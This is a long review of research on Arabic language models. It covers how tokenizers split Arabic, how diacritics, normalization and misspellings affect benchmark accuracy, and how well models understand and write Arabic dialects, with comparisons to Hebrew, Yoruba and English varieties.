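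Alakeel and colleagues present Fanar as the only model in their comparison whose tokenizer takes word structure into account, but they probably tested a version with a different tokenizer. They used Fanar-1-9B, the only size in QCRI's *Fanar* collection on Hugging Face. According to the 2025 report, QCRI built its 9-billion-parameter model on Google's Gemma 2 and kept a reduced version of Gemma's vocabulary, with 128,256 entries. The MorphBPE vocabulary has 76,800 entries and belongs to a separate 7-billion-parameter model. This would explain why Fanar splits words no more accurately than ALLaM in the table, and it means that Fanar's modest results are not evidence against MorphBPE.

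QCRI has since replaced both models. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model with 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma 3. The new model scores 7.3 points higher than the old 9-billion-parameter model on ArabicMMLU, a test of general knowledge in Arabic. Size and training data changed too, so the gain is not evidence about tokenizers. A developer who builds on an existing model normally keeps most of its vocabulary. The team chose Gemma partly because it already handled Arabic well and because training a model of that size from scratch would have exceeded the team's computing budget. For a developer with limited resources, those advantages can easily outweigh the benefit of a better tokenizer.

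Experiments in other languages have had mixed results. *MoVoC* presents a tokenizer for languages written in the Ge'ez script of Ethiopia and Eritrea. The tokenizer follows word structure more closely than ordinary byte-pair encoding but does not significantly improve translation. *MorphTok* reports better translation for Indian languages. In *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025), the choice between byte-pair encoding and the Unigram algorithm mattered more than how closely tokens matched word structure. *Tokens with Meaning* (2025) describes a Turkish tokenizer in which 90% of tokens are real words or word parts. Given the Ge'ez result, such a figure is not proof of a better model.

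Alakeel and colleagues also review broader studies. Arnett and colleagues (2025) compared tokenizers in 70 languages and found that how closely the tokenizers' splits matched word structure explained little of the difference in performance. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, attribute the problem to inefficient tokenization and a shortage of data rather than to a failure to model word structure. Ismayilzada and colleagues (2025) tested models on invented roots in Turkish and Finnish, and even the best ones struggled. GPT-4's success in Arabic may therefore not carry over to languages that build words by adding one suffix after another.

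### Token counts and accuracy

If high token counts caused most of the errors in Arabic, models with the same counts should lose about the same amount of accuracy there. In the medical study they don't:

| Model | Tokens per Arabic word | Accuracy in Arabic | Accuracy in English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.39 | 62.4% | 62.9% | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.06 | 50.3% | 57.8% | 7.5 |
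| Meditron 3 70B | 2.45 | 50.5% | 58.8% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.42 | 42.1% | 57.6% | 15.5 |
| Med42-70B | 2.42 | 33.6% | 53.2% | 19.6 |

The last three models split the text into tokens almost identically, yet their gaps range from 8 to 20 points. DeepSeek's token count is nearly as high, but its gap is close to zero. The English questions came from Google Translate, whose mistakes may have lowered the English scores, so the true gaps could be somewhat larger. Still, tokenization can't explain why the gaps differ so much. It may hurt all these models, with some making up for it through better training.

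*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya et al., 2025) tested different tokenizers on the same model, a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. Enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 entries reduced the number of tokens per Arabic word from 1.37 to 1.10, but accuracy on four Arabic benchmarks did not rise consistently with vocabulary size. Changing the rule that first splits text into rough words also made little difference.

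Researchers got better results by replacing Llama's own tokenizer with ones trained on text similar to the model's training data. Accuracy on true-or-false questions about Arab culture rose from 70% to 72–75%. The researchers describe the benefit as consistent across all four benchmarks, but two of these are four-option multiple-choice tests on which every version of the model scored 24–27%. Guessing would give 25%, so those two tests can't show whether one tokenizer is better than another.

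Models tend to be less accurate in languages that need more tokens per word. *The Token Tax* (Lundin and colleagues, 2025) examines this relationship for ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations, but the trend was statistically significant in only 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. Languages with little training text also tend to have high token counts, and the researchers acknowledge that their figures probably combine the effects of both.

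A similar pattern appears in questions about dates and times. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that answers to one set of Arabic questions tended to be less accurate when the tokenizer split the dates into more pieces (a correlation of −0.54). In English, German and Chinese, the correlation was between −0.15 and −0.01. Models may handle fragmented dates better in languages they have seen a great deal of than in Arabic.

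Researchers can test this more directly by splitting the same text into tokens in different ways. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions in several languages. Accuracy fell as the splits became finer, and it fell less in English than in Hungarian and Basque. The words stayed the same, so the tokenization must have caused the drop. But the models had rarely if ever seen these splits in training, so the experiment measures how well they handle unfamiliar splits, whereas an ordinary Arabic word, however badly split, is usually split the same way every time.

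### Consistency and refusal

These experiments all measure accuracy, and none tests whether a model makes the same decision on two versions of a request. Token counts alone are unlikely to explain differences between MSA and Egyptian, because all seven tokenizers that Alakeel and colleagues tested used fewer tokens per word for Egyptian. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, used 1.94 for Egyptian and 2.15 for MSA. This is partly because the Egyptian words in the sample have fewer parts, averaging 1.6 against 1.8 for MSA. Per part, six of the seven tokenizers used more tokens for Egyptian, but only by 3–14%. The Egyptian sample consists of telephone conversations, so transcribers chose the spelling, and text that people type themselves may be split into more tokens per word. Diacritics are more likely to cause problems, because adding them raises the token count.

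*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) suggests that a model may fail to apply its safety training when the tokenizer splits the words for a dangerous idea into fragments. The paper offers this as a conjecture and calls the effect of fragmentation on such behaviour "unmapped". Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested a related explanation for the safety differences in their South Asian data. They ran 5,000 translated prompts through two multilingual tokenizers, found nothing that either could not represent, and concluded that poor script coverage did not cause the differences. But a tokenizer can represent every word and still split it badly. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also used tokenizers from IndicBERT and XLM-R, not from the chatbots they had evaluated.

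*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) provides evidence that tokenization alone can affect refusal. How much it contributes to the differences between varieties of Arabic is unclear, because switching from MSA to dialect changes the words and how often the model has seen them, as well as the tokens. Separating these causes would require giving the same safety training to models that differ only in their tokenizers, like those in the MorphBPE experiments, and testing them on the same paired prompts in MSA and dialect.

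## Diacritics and spelling variants

Adding diacritics to a request changes its tokens but keeps its words, so it isolates the effect of tokenization better than switching to a dialect does. The marks also add information, and how much depends on which ones the writer uses.

### What the marks tell a reader

Some diacritics distinguish one word from another, as with *kātib* (writer) and *kātab* (he corresponded with). *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild* (Elgamal, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the letters m-n, which can be *min* (from), *man* (who), *manna* (he granted) or *mannun* (a favour). Other diacritics only show a noun's case (its role in the sentence) and whether it is definite, as in the endings of *kātibu*, *kātibun* and *kātibin*, which all mean "writer". Readers can usually work this out from the rest of the sentence.

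Elgamal and colleagues collected the figures on how often each genre uses diacritics. They also took 500 marked words from each genre and noted what the marks do. One word can count in both of the last two columns:

| Genre | Words with a diacritic | Diacritics per marked word | Marks identify the word | Marks show case or definiteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 82.6% | 3.2 | 99% | 45% |
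| Poetry | 53.8% | 2.1 | 75% | 47% |
| Novels | 5.6% | 1.4 | 32% | 58% |
| ChatGPT output | 5.3% | 1.9 | 56% | 54% |
| UN documents | 1.4% | 1.2 | 29% | 47% |
| News | 1.3% | 1.1 | 25% | 68% |

The true figure for news is probably even lower, because the researchers left out two news sources that used hardly any diacritics. Most of the case marks in news are a single ending, *-an*, as in *shukran* (thanks). In UN documents, a quarter of the marked words have a vowel that marks the passive and distinguishes "he requests" (*yaṭlub*) from "is requested" (*yuṭlab*). The ChatGPT text came from an older model, GPT-3.5, which had been asked to correct unmarked Arabic and added diacritics unprompted. About 7% of its marked words contained a mistake, more than in any human-written genre.

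### Nine models, three levels of marking

Inoue and colleagues compared text with no diacritics, with its natural diacritics and with full diacritics. They first counted tokens in the 6,000 words to which Elgamal and colleagues had added full diacritics by hand. GPT-4o's tokenizer used 2.4 tokens per word without diacritics, 4.1 with the natural ones and 6.3 with all of them. For Jais 2, the figures were 1.9, 5.5 and 10.1. GPT-4o's vocabulary has only 92 entries that contain a diacritic, and Jais 2's has five.

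Elgamal and colleagues chose these words because each had at least one natural diacritic, so the middle figures, such as GPT-4o's 4.1 tokens per word, are averages for marked words rather than ordinary text. In news, where 1.3% of words are marked, an extra 1.7 tokens on each marked word would raise the overall average by only about 0.02 tokens per word.

The marked and unmarked forms of a word also share few tokens. Inoue and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of different tokens that two versions share divided by the number that appear in either. The toy tokenizer from the first section keeps unmarked *ktb* whole but splits *kataba* into single characters, so the two share no tokens and score 0. It splits *kAtb* into four letters even without diacritics, and the marked form adds two vowels to those four, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Real tokenizers scored from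 0.01 to 0.13 when text without diacritics was compared with the same text fully marked. ALLaM's tokenizer, which leaves most words whole, scored lowest. Llama 3.1's scored highest because it splits even unmarked Arabic into small pieces.

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises it in a series of layers. For the eight models other than GPT-4o, Inoue and colleagues averaged the token vectors for each form of a word and compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. At the first layer, the unmarked and fully marked forms were the least similar pair in every model. By the middle layers, similarity was close to 1. But in those layers the vectors of unrelated words also point in nearly the same direction, so this doesn't show that the models treated the two forms as the same word.

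The second half of the study tested accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: ArabicMMLU (14,455 school exam questions), ArabCulture (3,482 questions about everyday life in 13 Arab countries) and AraTrust (522 questions about trustworthiness). The instructions were in English, and only the Arabic questions and answer options changed. Each cell gives the result with no, natural and full diacritics:

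| Model | Tokens per word | ArabicMMLU, % | AraTrust, % | ArabCulture, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 / 4.1 / 6.3 | 80.7 / 80.8 / 79.4 | 92.9 / 92.5 / 92.9 | 88.2 / 88.3 / 87.2 |
| ALLaM | 1.4 / 2.7 / 4.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 / 64.2 | 83.3 / 83.5 / 77.0 | 37.1 / 37.2 / 35.3 |
| Fanar | 2.4 / 4.2 / 6.7 | 65.3 / 65.3 / 55.6 | 85.4 / 85.4 / 78.0 | 44.7 / 44.9 / 42.4 |
| Qwen3 | 2.4 / 4.7 / 7.8 | 62.5 / 62.4 / 56.6 | 85.1 / 84.7 / 83.1 | 35.0 / 35.0 / 33.3 |
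| Aya Expanse | 2.2 / 4.6 / 7.8 | 58.9 / 59.2 / 50.7 | 85.6 / 85.4 / 76.4 | 35.0 / 34.9 / 32.9 |
| Jais 2 | 1.9 / 5.5 / 10.1 | 58.6 / 58.7 / 50.9 | 73.6 / 73.6 / 63.4 | 36.9 / 36.8 / 37.0 |
| Jais | 1.9 / 5.0 / 9.3 | 58.2 / 58.1 / 46.3 | 78.7 / 79.5 / 56.5 | 42.3 / 42.7 / 40.0 |
| AceGPT | 2.6 / 4.2 / 5.8 | 57.2 / 57.0 / 46.1 | 68.8 / 69.2 / 58.8 | 35.3 / 35.4 / 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.6 / 4.2 / 5.8 | 56.2 / 56.4 / 42.5 | 83.3 / 83.5 / 62.1 | 35.4 / 35.3 / 33.4 |
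| Average | | 63.1 / 63.1 / 54.7 | 81.9 / 81.9 / 72.0 | 43.3 / 43.4 / 41.8 |

Full diacritics lowered accuracy significantly in 23 of the 27 comparisons with natural diacritics. The losses on ArabCulture look small because most of the open models were already close to 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing among three options, and had little room to fall.

Removing the natural diacritics made almost no difference to the averages, mainly because about 83% of the questions had none to remove. Inoue and colleagues therefore also scored the questions with diacritics separately. On these, the average across the three benchmarks was 67.4% with the diacritics and 67.0% without. In the full benchmarks, five of the 27 comparisons between natural and no diacritics were significant, and in four of those five, scores were higher with the diacritics. Natural diacritics probably help a little, but the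 largest gain, 4.7 points for Jais on AraTrust, was only four more correct answers out of 84.

### Broken words or wrong marks?

Inoue and colleagues link the losses under full diacritics to fragmentation, in which the marks split words into many small tokens that the models handle poorly. But the program that added the marks to the benchmarks makes mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. Its word accuracy was 88.9%, so about one word in nine was wrong. At that rate, a 15-word question would have an 83% chance of containing at least one wrong word, if errors are independent.

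The real error rate on the benchmarks is uncertain. Elgamal and colleagues, who built this version of the program, measured the 88.9% on words that already had some natural diacritics to guide it. On unmarked news text, the program got 84.5% of words right by the original answer key, and 89.7% by a revised one that accepts valid alternatives. Many of the errors are harmless, because the scoring requires every mark in a word to match. Over half of the errors they examined involved words missing from the program's dictionary, and in their example the program left the word unmarked. Other errors change the meaning, as when the program turned *wa-man*, "and who", into a form of "and favour" in a line of poetry.

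The results suggest that fragmentation is not the whole explanation. Across the nine models, the loss on ArabicMMLU has essentially no correlation with the number of tokens per fully marked word. Llama 3.1 lost the most, 13.9 points, with 5.8 tokens per word, while Jais 2 lost 7.8 points with 10.1. Fanar's first-layer vectors changed less than those of the other open models, but it still lost 9.7 points.

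GPT-4o received the same faulty diacritics but lost only 1.4 points, so most of the questions must have remained answerable. Today's leading models may well lose even less, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

The best evidence on why added diacritics lower accuracy comes from the 2,437 ArabicMMLU questions that already had natural ones. People had marked many of these questions heavily, with 3.1 diacritics per marked word, almost as many as in children's books. The nine models averaged 65.2% without diacritics and 65.5% with the natural ones, so the marks people added did no net harm. Accuracy fell to 55.5% after the program added the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the program also marked words that people had left bare, and because some questions may depend on the natural marks for their meaning, which could hide harm from fragmentation. Even so, wrong or unusual marks may cause much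 of the loss.

A cleaner test is now possible using a program that adds diacritics, such as the one described in *Advancing Arabic Diacritization* (Mohamed and Mubarak, 2025). Its word error rate is 2.7% on recent news text, although standards for full diacritics differ between test sets. Researchers could also give models two versions of each question, one with correct marks and one with the same number of wrong marks. The two would have similar token counts, so any difference in accuracy would come from the wrong marks.

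These results concern accuracy, not consistency, and Inoue and colleagues do not report flip rates. Their questions are also nearly all in MSA.

### Normalization

Developers can avoid much of this variation by removing it before the model receives the text. This is called normalization, and for Arabic it usually means deleting diacritics and merging letters that writers often confuse. *SHAMS* (2026), a test of Levantine pronunciation, describes the letter rules as ones that most Arabic language processing applies by default. *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), a paper on translating English into Arabic dialects, lists them in full. Each rule can merge words that are different:

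| Rule | Words that become identical |
|---|---|
| Replace أ, إ and آ with ا | سأل "asked" and سال "leaked" |
| Replace ة with ه | كتابة "writing" and كتابه "his book" |
| Replace ى with ي | على "on" and علي "Ali" |
| Delete diacritics | *kātib* "writer" and *kātab* "he corresponded with" |

The guidelines for writers in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) count a spelling as wrong only if it changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read. The paper also reproduces a list of more than 20 spellings, found in a 2017 Google search, of one Egyptian word meaning "he does not say it".

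Normalization is easiest to defend when evaluators use it only for scoring. In the translation paper, applying the rules to both the model's output and the reference translations raised scores by an average of 1.56 points, with gains ranging from 0.64 for Moroccan Arabic to 2.68 for Saudi Arabic. The translations had not changed, so spelling differences had lowered the original scores.

Normalizing a user's message is riskier. It guarantees consistency across spellings with and without the hamza, because the model receives the same text for both. But the model also receives the same text for "asked" and "leaked", and has to use context to tell them apart.

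*AraToken* (Kashirskiy, Lipinski and Makarov, 2025) measures how much normalization reduces the number of tokens per word. It compares tokenizers trained on Arabic Wikipedia and web text, with and without rules that merge the alif forms and standardize digits and punctuation. With diacritics deleted in both cases, the rules reduced the best tokenizer's count from 1.311 tokens per word to 1.199, or by 8.5%. The abstract gives 18%, which the paper's own figures do not support. Even 8.5% is probably too high, because the normalized tokenizer also had a larger vocabulary, 150,000 entries instead of 80,000. With a vocabulary of 76,000 entries, it used 1.229 tokens per word, about 6% fewer than the unnormalized one. Deleting diacritics reduced the count by only about 2%, as one would expect from text that contains so few.

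They then added the new Arabic tokens to an existing model, Qwen3-0.6B, and trained it briefly. Its loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 3.03 with merged alif forms and 2.43 with separate ones. Shorter tokens also lower the loss, because it is averaged per token, but the token counts differ too little to explain a 20% gap. Kashirskiy and colleagues conclude that the alif forms carry useful information. The gap may instead have arisen because Qwen3 had already learned ordinary Arabic spelling and had to adjust to the merged version. Either explanation counts against merging the forms when adapting an existing model, though the evidence comes from one very small model that the researchers did not test on any practical task.

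Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, object to deleting diacritics in any language. They argue that models trained on stripped text never learn to handle the marks, and that developers rarely document what they removed, so users can't tell. For example, GreekBERT, which was trained without accents, cannot distinguish *nómos* (law) from *nomós* (county) and performs poorly at analysing word forms. A common stripping method, which separates each character into a base and its marks and then deletes the marks, is especially crude for Arabic. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, treats أ as an alif plus a hamza, so this method also deletes the hamza and turns "asked" into "leaked".

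Gorman and Pinter do favour one kind of normalization, which standardizes the encoding without changing how the text looks. When an Arabic letter has both a shadda and a vowel mark, a file can store them in either order. Readers can't see the difference, but a tokenizer receives different strings, so two prompts that look identical can have different tokens. Elgamal and colleagues found the shadda first in 59.6% of such cases in news and 65.1% in ChatGPT's output. Evaluators who test diacritics should therefore standardize the order first.

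The results from Inoue and colleagues mostly support Gorman and Pinter on natural diacritics, since deleting these marks brought no benefit on average. Deleting the marks from fully marked text, such as a passage from a children's book, would probably help several current models answer better, but it might make the passage ambiguous. Training models on more marked text would avoid this trade-off.

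### Hebrew and Yoruba

Hebrew also leaves most vowels to optional marks, which appear mainly in teaching materials and religious texts. Gorman and Pinter compared one marked sentence in each language with its stripped version. An early Llama tokenizer split the Hebrew sentence into 98 tokens with marks and 42 without, and the Arabic sentence into 62 with marks and 28 without. Marks in Spanish added a single token to a total of 62. Marks therefore fragment Hebrew as well as Arabic, but token counts from single sentences can't show how much accuracy models lose on Hebrew.

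Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, allows the opposite test, removing the marks, because its standard spelling includes them. The marks show tone and distinguish some letters. According to *Yo-ByT5* (2026), 85% of the words in a corpus of about a million carry marks, and 32% of the different word forms have at least two valid readings once the marks are removed. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) gives the example of *ede*, which without marks can mean "language", "crayfish" or "trap". People writing online, including on news sites, often leave the marks out.

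*Robust Yorùbá Named Entity Recognition through Simple Mixed Training* tested how well a model finds the names of people, places and organizations in Yoruba text. The model's F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.832 on text with diacritics and fell to 0.584 when they were removed. Training on an equal mix of text with and without diacritics raised the score on text without them to 0.842. The model had therefore done poorly at first because it was unfamiliar with such text, not because the text lacked necessary information. If the same is true of Arabic, training on text with full diacritics should recover much of the accuracy that models lose on it. This is a guess, because the Yoruba experiment used an older, small model and an easier task.

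### Misspellings and refusal

Users misspell words in ways that no normalization rule covers. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues simulated typing mistakes based on each language's keyboard and tested 18 open models. The models were generally more accurate on misspelled text in languages with plenty of training text. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA*, Okewunmi, James and colleagues (2025) found that as they added errors, accuracy fell gradually in English but much more sharply in Yoruba. At their 40% noise level, GPT-4o's comprehension of Yoruba fell by more than half.

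*Jais 3* (2026), which describes a recent Arabic-centred model, addresses these variants through training instead of normalization. Native speakers wrote prompts with missing dots, ta marbuta typed as *h*, words run together and dialect mixed into MSA. The developers used these prompts to generate several thousand examples that teach the model to answer the question the user evidently meant. They also built a set in which the misspelling leaves the meaning ambiguous, but they did not use it in the final training.

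Nobody appears to have published a test of whether diacritics change a model's decision to refuse. Zbib and colleagues called this important future work in August 2026. They measured refusal on "noisy Arabic" but kept no record of how they produced the noise, so nobody can trace their results to particular misspellings. The nearest substitute is AraTrust, which uses only multiple-choice questions. Most models picked the wrong option more often when the text had full diacritics, but this doesn't show that diacritics would change whether they refuse real requests.

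Testing missing hamzas is even more important than testing full diacritics, because ordinary users omit hamzas all the time and rarely mark every vowel. Inoue and colleagues did not vary the hamza. An evaluator could do so by replacing أ with ا throughout a set of paired prompts, excluding pairs where the change produces a different word, as it does with سأل.

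## Understanding and answering in dialect

Switching to a dialect changes a request far more than adding diacritics or leaving out a hamza. Someone who writes to a chatbot in Moroccan Arabic needs it to understand the message and reason about it as well as it would in MSA, and may also want a reply in Moroccan. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models in eight dialects and concluded that the models understood dialect better than they produced it. Later studies have used harder questions, more dialects and newer models.

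### Exam questions in five dialects

For *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) commissioned native and near-native speakers to translate 3,135 English multiple-choice questions into five dialects. The questions cover 32 subjects, from algebra to virology. The researchers tested 19 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and later added the much larger Jais 2 70B. Guessing would give 25%. Word overlap in the table is the Jaccard similarity between each dialect's vocabulary and that of the MSA version:

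| Variety | Average of 19 models | Jais 2 70B | Word overlap with MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | 76.2% | |
| MSA | 51.9% | 70.7% | 1 |
| Emirati | 49.8% | 68.8% | 0.61 |
| Egyptian | 48.9% | 68.0% | 0.59 |
| Saudi | 48.2% | 68.0% | 0.70 |
| Syrian | 46.6% | 66.0% | 0.51 |
| Moroccan | 45.0% | 65.0% | 0.41 |

All 19 models do worse in dialect than in MSA, by 4.2 points on average. The drop from English to MSA is larger, at 10.9 points. Moroccan shares the fewest words with MSA and has the lowest scores. Jais 2 70B is far more accurate than the average model, but it still scores 3.5 points lower in dialect than in MSA.

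Some of the gap may come from the questions rather than the models. Altakrori and colleagues also ran the Arabic questions through Google Translate and gave the models the English results. Average accuracy was 57.2% on questions translated from MSA and about 53.3% on those translated from dialect, so a gap of 3.9 points remained even when the models read only English. Google Translate may have misread the dialects. Alternatively, the human translators may have made some questions less clear when they wrote the dialect versions, in which case that part of the original gap was not due to the models. Native speakers who checked a sample found inaccuracies in about 5% of the translations.

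The test could also understate how hard everyday dialect is. Exam questions are full of technical terms, and translators had instructions to keep MSA words where they sounded natural and not to overdo the dialect. This bears on the debate over whether skill in MSA carries over to dialect. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of Arabic language technology, describes the dialects as distinct varieties that each need their own resources. A gap of 4 points suggests that much of a language model's skill in MSA does carry over, at least for formal questions.

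The models did not need to recognize a dialect to answer questions in it. When asked which of six varieties a question was in, they were right 18% of the time, about the same as guessing. Naming the dialect in the prompt lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average, and by 16 points for Gemma 3 12B on Syrian.

### Conversations from 13 countries

Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, used a test closer to ordinary conversation. ArabCulture-Dialogue contains 3,471 short dialogues about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each in both MSA and the country's dialect. The model picks the best of three possible next lines. In one dialogue, a man explains what he was doing with an incense burner at an Emirati wedding. The correct option is that he was perfuming the guests, and one incorrect option is that he was disinfecting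 them.

GPT-5 picked the right reply 94.3% of the time in MSA and 94.8% in dialect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.2% and 93.9%. Both models date from 2025, so today's best models probably have little trouble with this task. Smaller open models usually did worse in dialect than in MSA. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 67.1% to 60.9%. On questions about customs specific to Morocco, it fell from 72.8% in MSA to 48.5% in Moroccan. The questions were the same, so the model had learned about many of the customs but could not apply that knowledge when people discussed them in Moroccan.

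Picking a reply doesn't require understanding every word, so translation is a stricter test. Al Kautsar and colleagues had models translate the dialogues from dialect into MSA. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored its own translations at 4.9 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and Qwen3 8B's at 2.9. But people also rated a sample in Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati, and their scores differed from the judge's by at most 0.32 points on average in each dialect. Understanding dialect is therefore mainly a problem for small models, at least in text like this. Native speakers wrote the dialect versions by translating from MSA, and the researchers acknowledge that some still read like translations.

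### More than one Egyptian

These benchmarks treat each country as if it had one dialect. "Egyptian" usually means the speech of educated people in Cairo. Many people in southern Egypt speak Sa'idi, which has less prestige. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) calls it the second most spoken dialect in the country.

Eida and colleagues took sentences from a Sa'idi collection and replaced Sa'idi forms with Cairene ones, usually one per sentence. This gave them 134 minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature being tested. They then made a third version of each sentence with a nonsense form. For example, they replaced the Cairene future prefix *h-* with *d-*, which does not mark the future in any Arabic dialect. Without this control, a low probability for Sa'idi could mean that the model treated it as a typing error.

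Five models each assigned a length-adjusted probability to the Cairene, Sa'idi and nonsense versions of each sentence. In four models, the Cairene version was the most probable about 80% of the time and the nonsense version about 2%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 50% and 11%. When the Cairene version was the most probable, the Sa'idi version was more probable than the nonsense one in about 90% of cases. The models had therefore learned something about Sa'idi grammar, but most of them still gave a Cairene form a higher probability in a Sa'idi sentence.

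A preliminary test in the same paper complicates this result. It compared the probabilities that models assigned to translations of the same sentences into MSA and the dialects of Cairo, Alexandria and Aswan. The MSA version was the most probable in every model except NileChat, which had received extra training on Egyptian text. But the version from Aswan, which is in the Sa'idi-speaking south, was more probable than the one from Cairo, so the advantage of Cairene grammar in the minimal pairs did not extend to whole sentences labelled by city. The Aswan translators may have written in a style closer to MSA.

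In the second half of the study, Eida and colleagues tested whether Sa'idi forms also lower accuracy. They used search patterns to change grammatical features in three sets of multiple-choice questions and gave three models the Cairene, Sa'idi and nonsense versions. When they changed one feature at a time, accuracy on the Cairene version ranged from 1.7 points above to 0.1 points below accuracy on the Sa'idi version.

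The paper emphasizes a much larger figure. Of the questions that NileChat answered correctly in Cairene, it answered 30–35% incorrectly in Sa'idi. But the reverse was nearly as common. The table shows the results for 13,400 items from an Egyptian version of ArabicMMLU, with counts worked out from the paper's percentages:

| Model | Right only in Cairene | Right only in Sa'idi | Items where the result differs | Net loss in Sa'idi |
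|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 569 | 382 | 7.1% | 1.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 414 | 326 | 5.5% | 0.7 points |
| NileChat 4B | 1,870 | 1,805 | 27.4% | 0.5 points |

NileChat changes its answers very often but shows hardly any bias against Sa'idi here. Jais 2 changes its answers much less often, but the changes favour Cairene more clearly. Using McNemar's test, Eida and colleagues found the most consistent bias in Jais 2. The test assumes independent items, though, and the same question could appear several times with different features changed. Their set from *DialectalArabicMMLU*, for instance, has 6,739 items made from 3,135 questions. The p-values are therefore probably too low.

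Changing two or more features at once increased Jais 2's loss on the questions in the table to 3.9 points, and nonsense forms increased it to 8.6. Real Sa'idi text also has different vocabulary and spelling, which this experiment did not change, so the full effect could be larger.

Small losses in accuracy also occur with varieties of English. Eida and colleagues adapted their method from a study by Pan and colleagues (2025), who found losses of 0.5 to 5 points for less prestigious varieties of English. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models reasoned less well about questions in African American English and were more sensitive to small changes in wording. In *Large language models discriminate against speakers of German dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found that models were more likely to associate negative adjectives with dialects such as Bavarian than with standard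 German. A model could have this bias even if it answered questions equally well in both.

### Replies in dialect

One of the *AL-QASIDA* researchers wrote to ChatGPT in Egyptian and needed 14 turns to get a reply in Egyptian. To measure how common this is, Robinson and colleagues gave models prompts in eight dialects and scored each reply by multiplying two estimates between 0 and 1, one of how dialectal the text was and one of how likely it was to come from the right country. Almost all the scores were below 0.5, and most replies failed because they were in MSA. In a second test, which used English prompts requesting a particular dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for half of the dialects.

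Egyptian and Syrian annotators then read replies and translations from GPT-4o and Command R+. They found that the models wrote fluently and did what the prompts asked, but mostly in the wrong variety of Arabic. The annotators' fluency ratings did not fall as the text became more dialectal, which suggests that the models could write dialect even though they usually did not.

Newer models do much better when someone asks them for dialect. The table gives results from ArabCulture-Dialogue. Dialectness is the first of the two estimates above, averaged over translations from MSA into dialect. The last column shows how often an automatic language identifier gave a reply the exact label for the requested country's dialect:

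| Writer | Picks the right reply in dialect | Dialectness of translations | Exact dialect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | | 0.61 | |
| GPT-5 | 94.8% | 0.61 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 0.67 | 51% |
| Hala 9B | 73.3% | 0.06 | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.9% | 0.53 | 16% |
| ALLaM 7B | 39.8% | 0.46 | 36% |

The results for Hala and ALLaM show that understanding dialect and writing it are separate abilities. Hala picks the right reply far more often than ALLaM, but when asked to write in dialect it produces almost pure MSA. ALLaM does little better than guessing when picking replies, yet it is the best of the open models at writing dialect. A high dialectness score doesn't guarantee a good translation. Gemma 2's translations score 0.53 for dialectness, but the judge model gave them an overall rating of only 1.5 out of 5.

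The last column, where even GPT-5 and Gemini score only about 50%, is a misleading measure of how often models write the requested dialect. GPT-5 scores 99% for Morocco, 91% for Egypt and exactly zero for the UAE, Libya, Sudan and Yemen. Al Kautsar and colleagues attribute part of the problem to labels that don't match countries. For example, the program often labels Emirati replies as Najdi, a dialect of central Saudi Arabia, even when they are plainly in Gulf Arabic. Without the four countries that score zero, GPT-5 averages about 66%. If any dialect from the right region counts, it scores 93% for North Africa, 73% for Egypt and Sudan, 65% for the Levant and 61% for the Gulf.

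Even these figures include the program's mistakes. It recognized only 72% of GPT-5's MSA replies as MSA, although GPT-5's translations into MSA were no more dialectal than human translations. Neighbouring dialects also share many words. *AraDetox* (2026), which compared machine-written dialect with real online text, likewise found a clear match for Egyptian but a weaker distinction between Gulf and Levantine.

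The judge model's scores err in the other direction, in GPT-5's favour. GPT-5, acting as the judge, gave its own translations into dialect an average of 4.5 out of 5 and the native speakers' translations 3.9. The gap more likely reflects a bias towards its own style than a better command of the thirteen dialects. Together, the results suggest that GPT-5 can write recognizable dialect on request but may drift towards the dialect of a neighbouring country.

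The prompts in ArabCulture-Dialogue name the variety, so the results don't show what GPT-5 does when nobody asks for dialect. *AL-QASIDA* tests whether a model follows the user's own choice of variety, but its results are for models from 2024. The variety a model uses by default matters most for people with little schooling, who may struggle to follow an explanation or a warning in MSA.

But a bad imitation of a user's dialect can be worse than MSA. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to assess replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Eida and colleagues, the models often exaggerated features of the less prestigious varieties in ways the speakers took for mockery.

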